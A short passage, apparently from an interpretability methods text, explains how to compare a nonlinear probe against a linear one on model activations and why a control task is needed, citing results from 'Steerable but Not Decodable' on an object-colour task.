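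Finally, the researcher should fit a nonlinear reader to the same data and test it on the same held-out combinations. If it does clearly better, the activations contain information that the linear probe cannot read. The comparison needs a control, because a flexible reader can find patterns that have little to do with the model. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a nonlinear probe ranked the right answer among its top ten 82 to 88% of the time on a task about the colours of objects, but it scored 88 to 99% on the control task, so the first result could not be taken as success. If the nonlinear reader does no better than the linear one, the activations may still contain the information, since sparse coding also failed in the synthetic experiments when it had the wrong dictionary.
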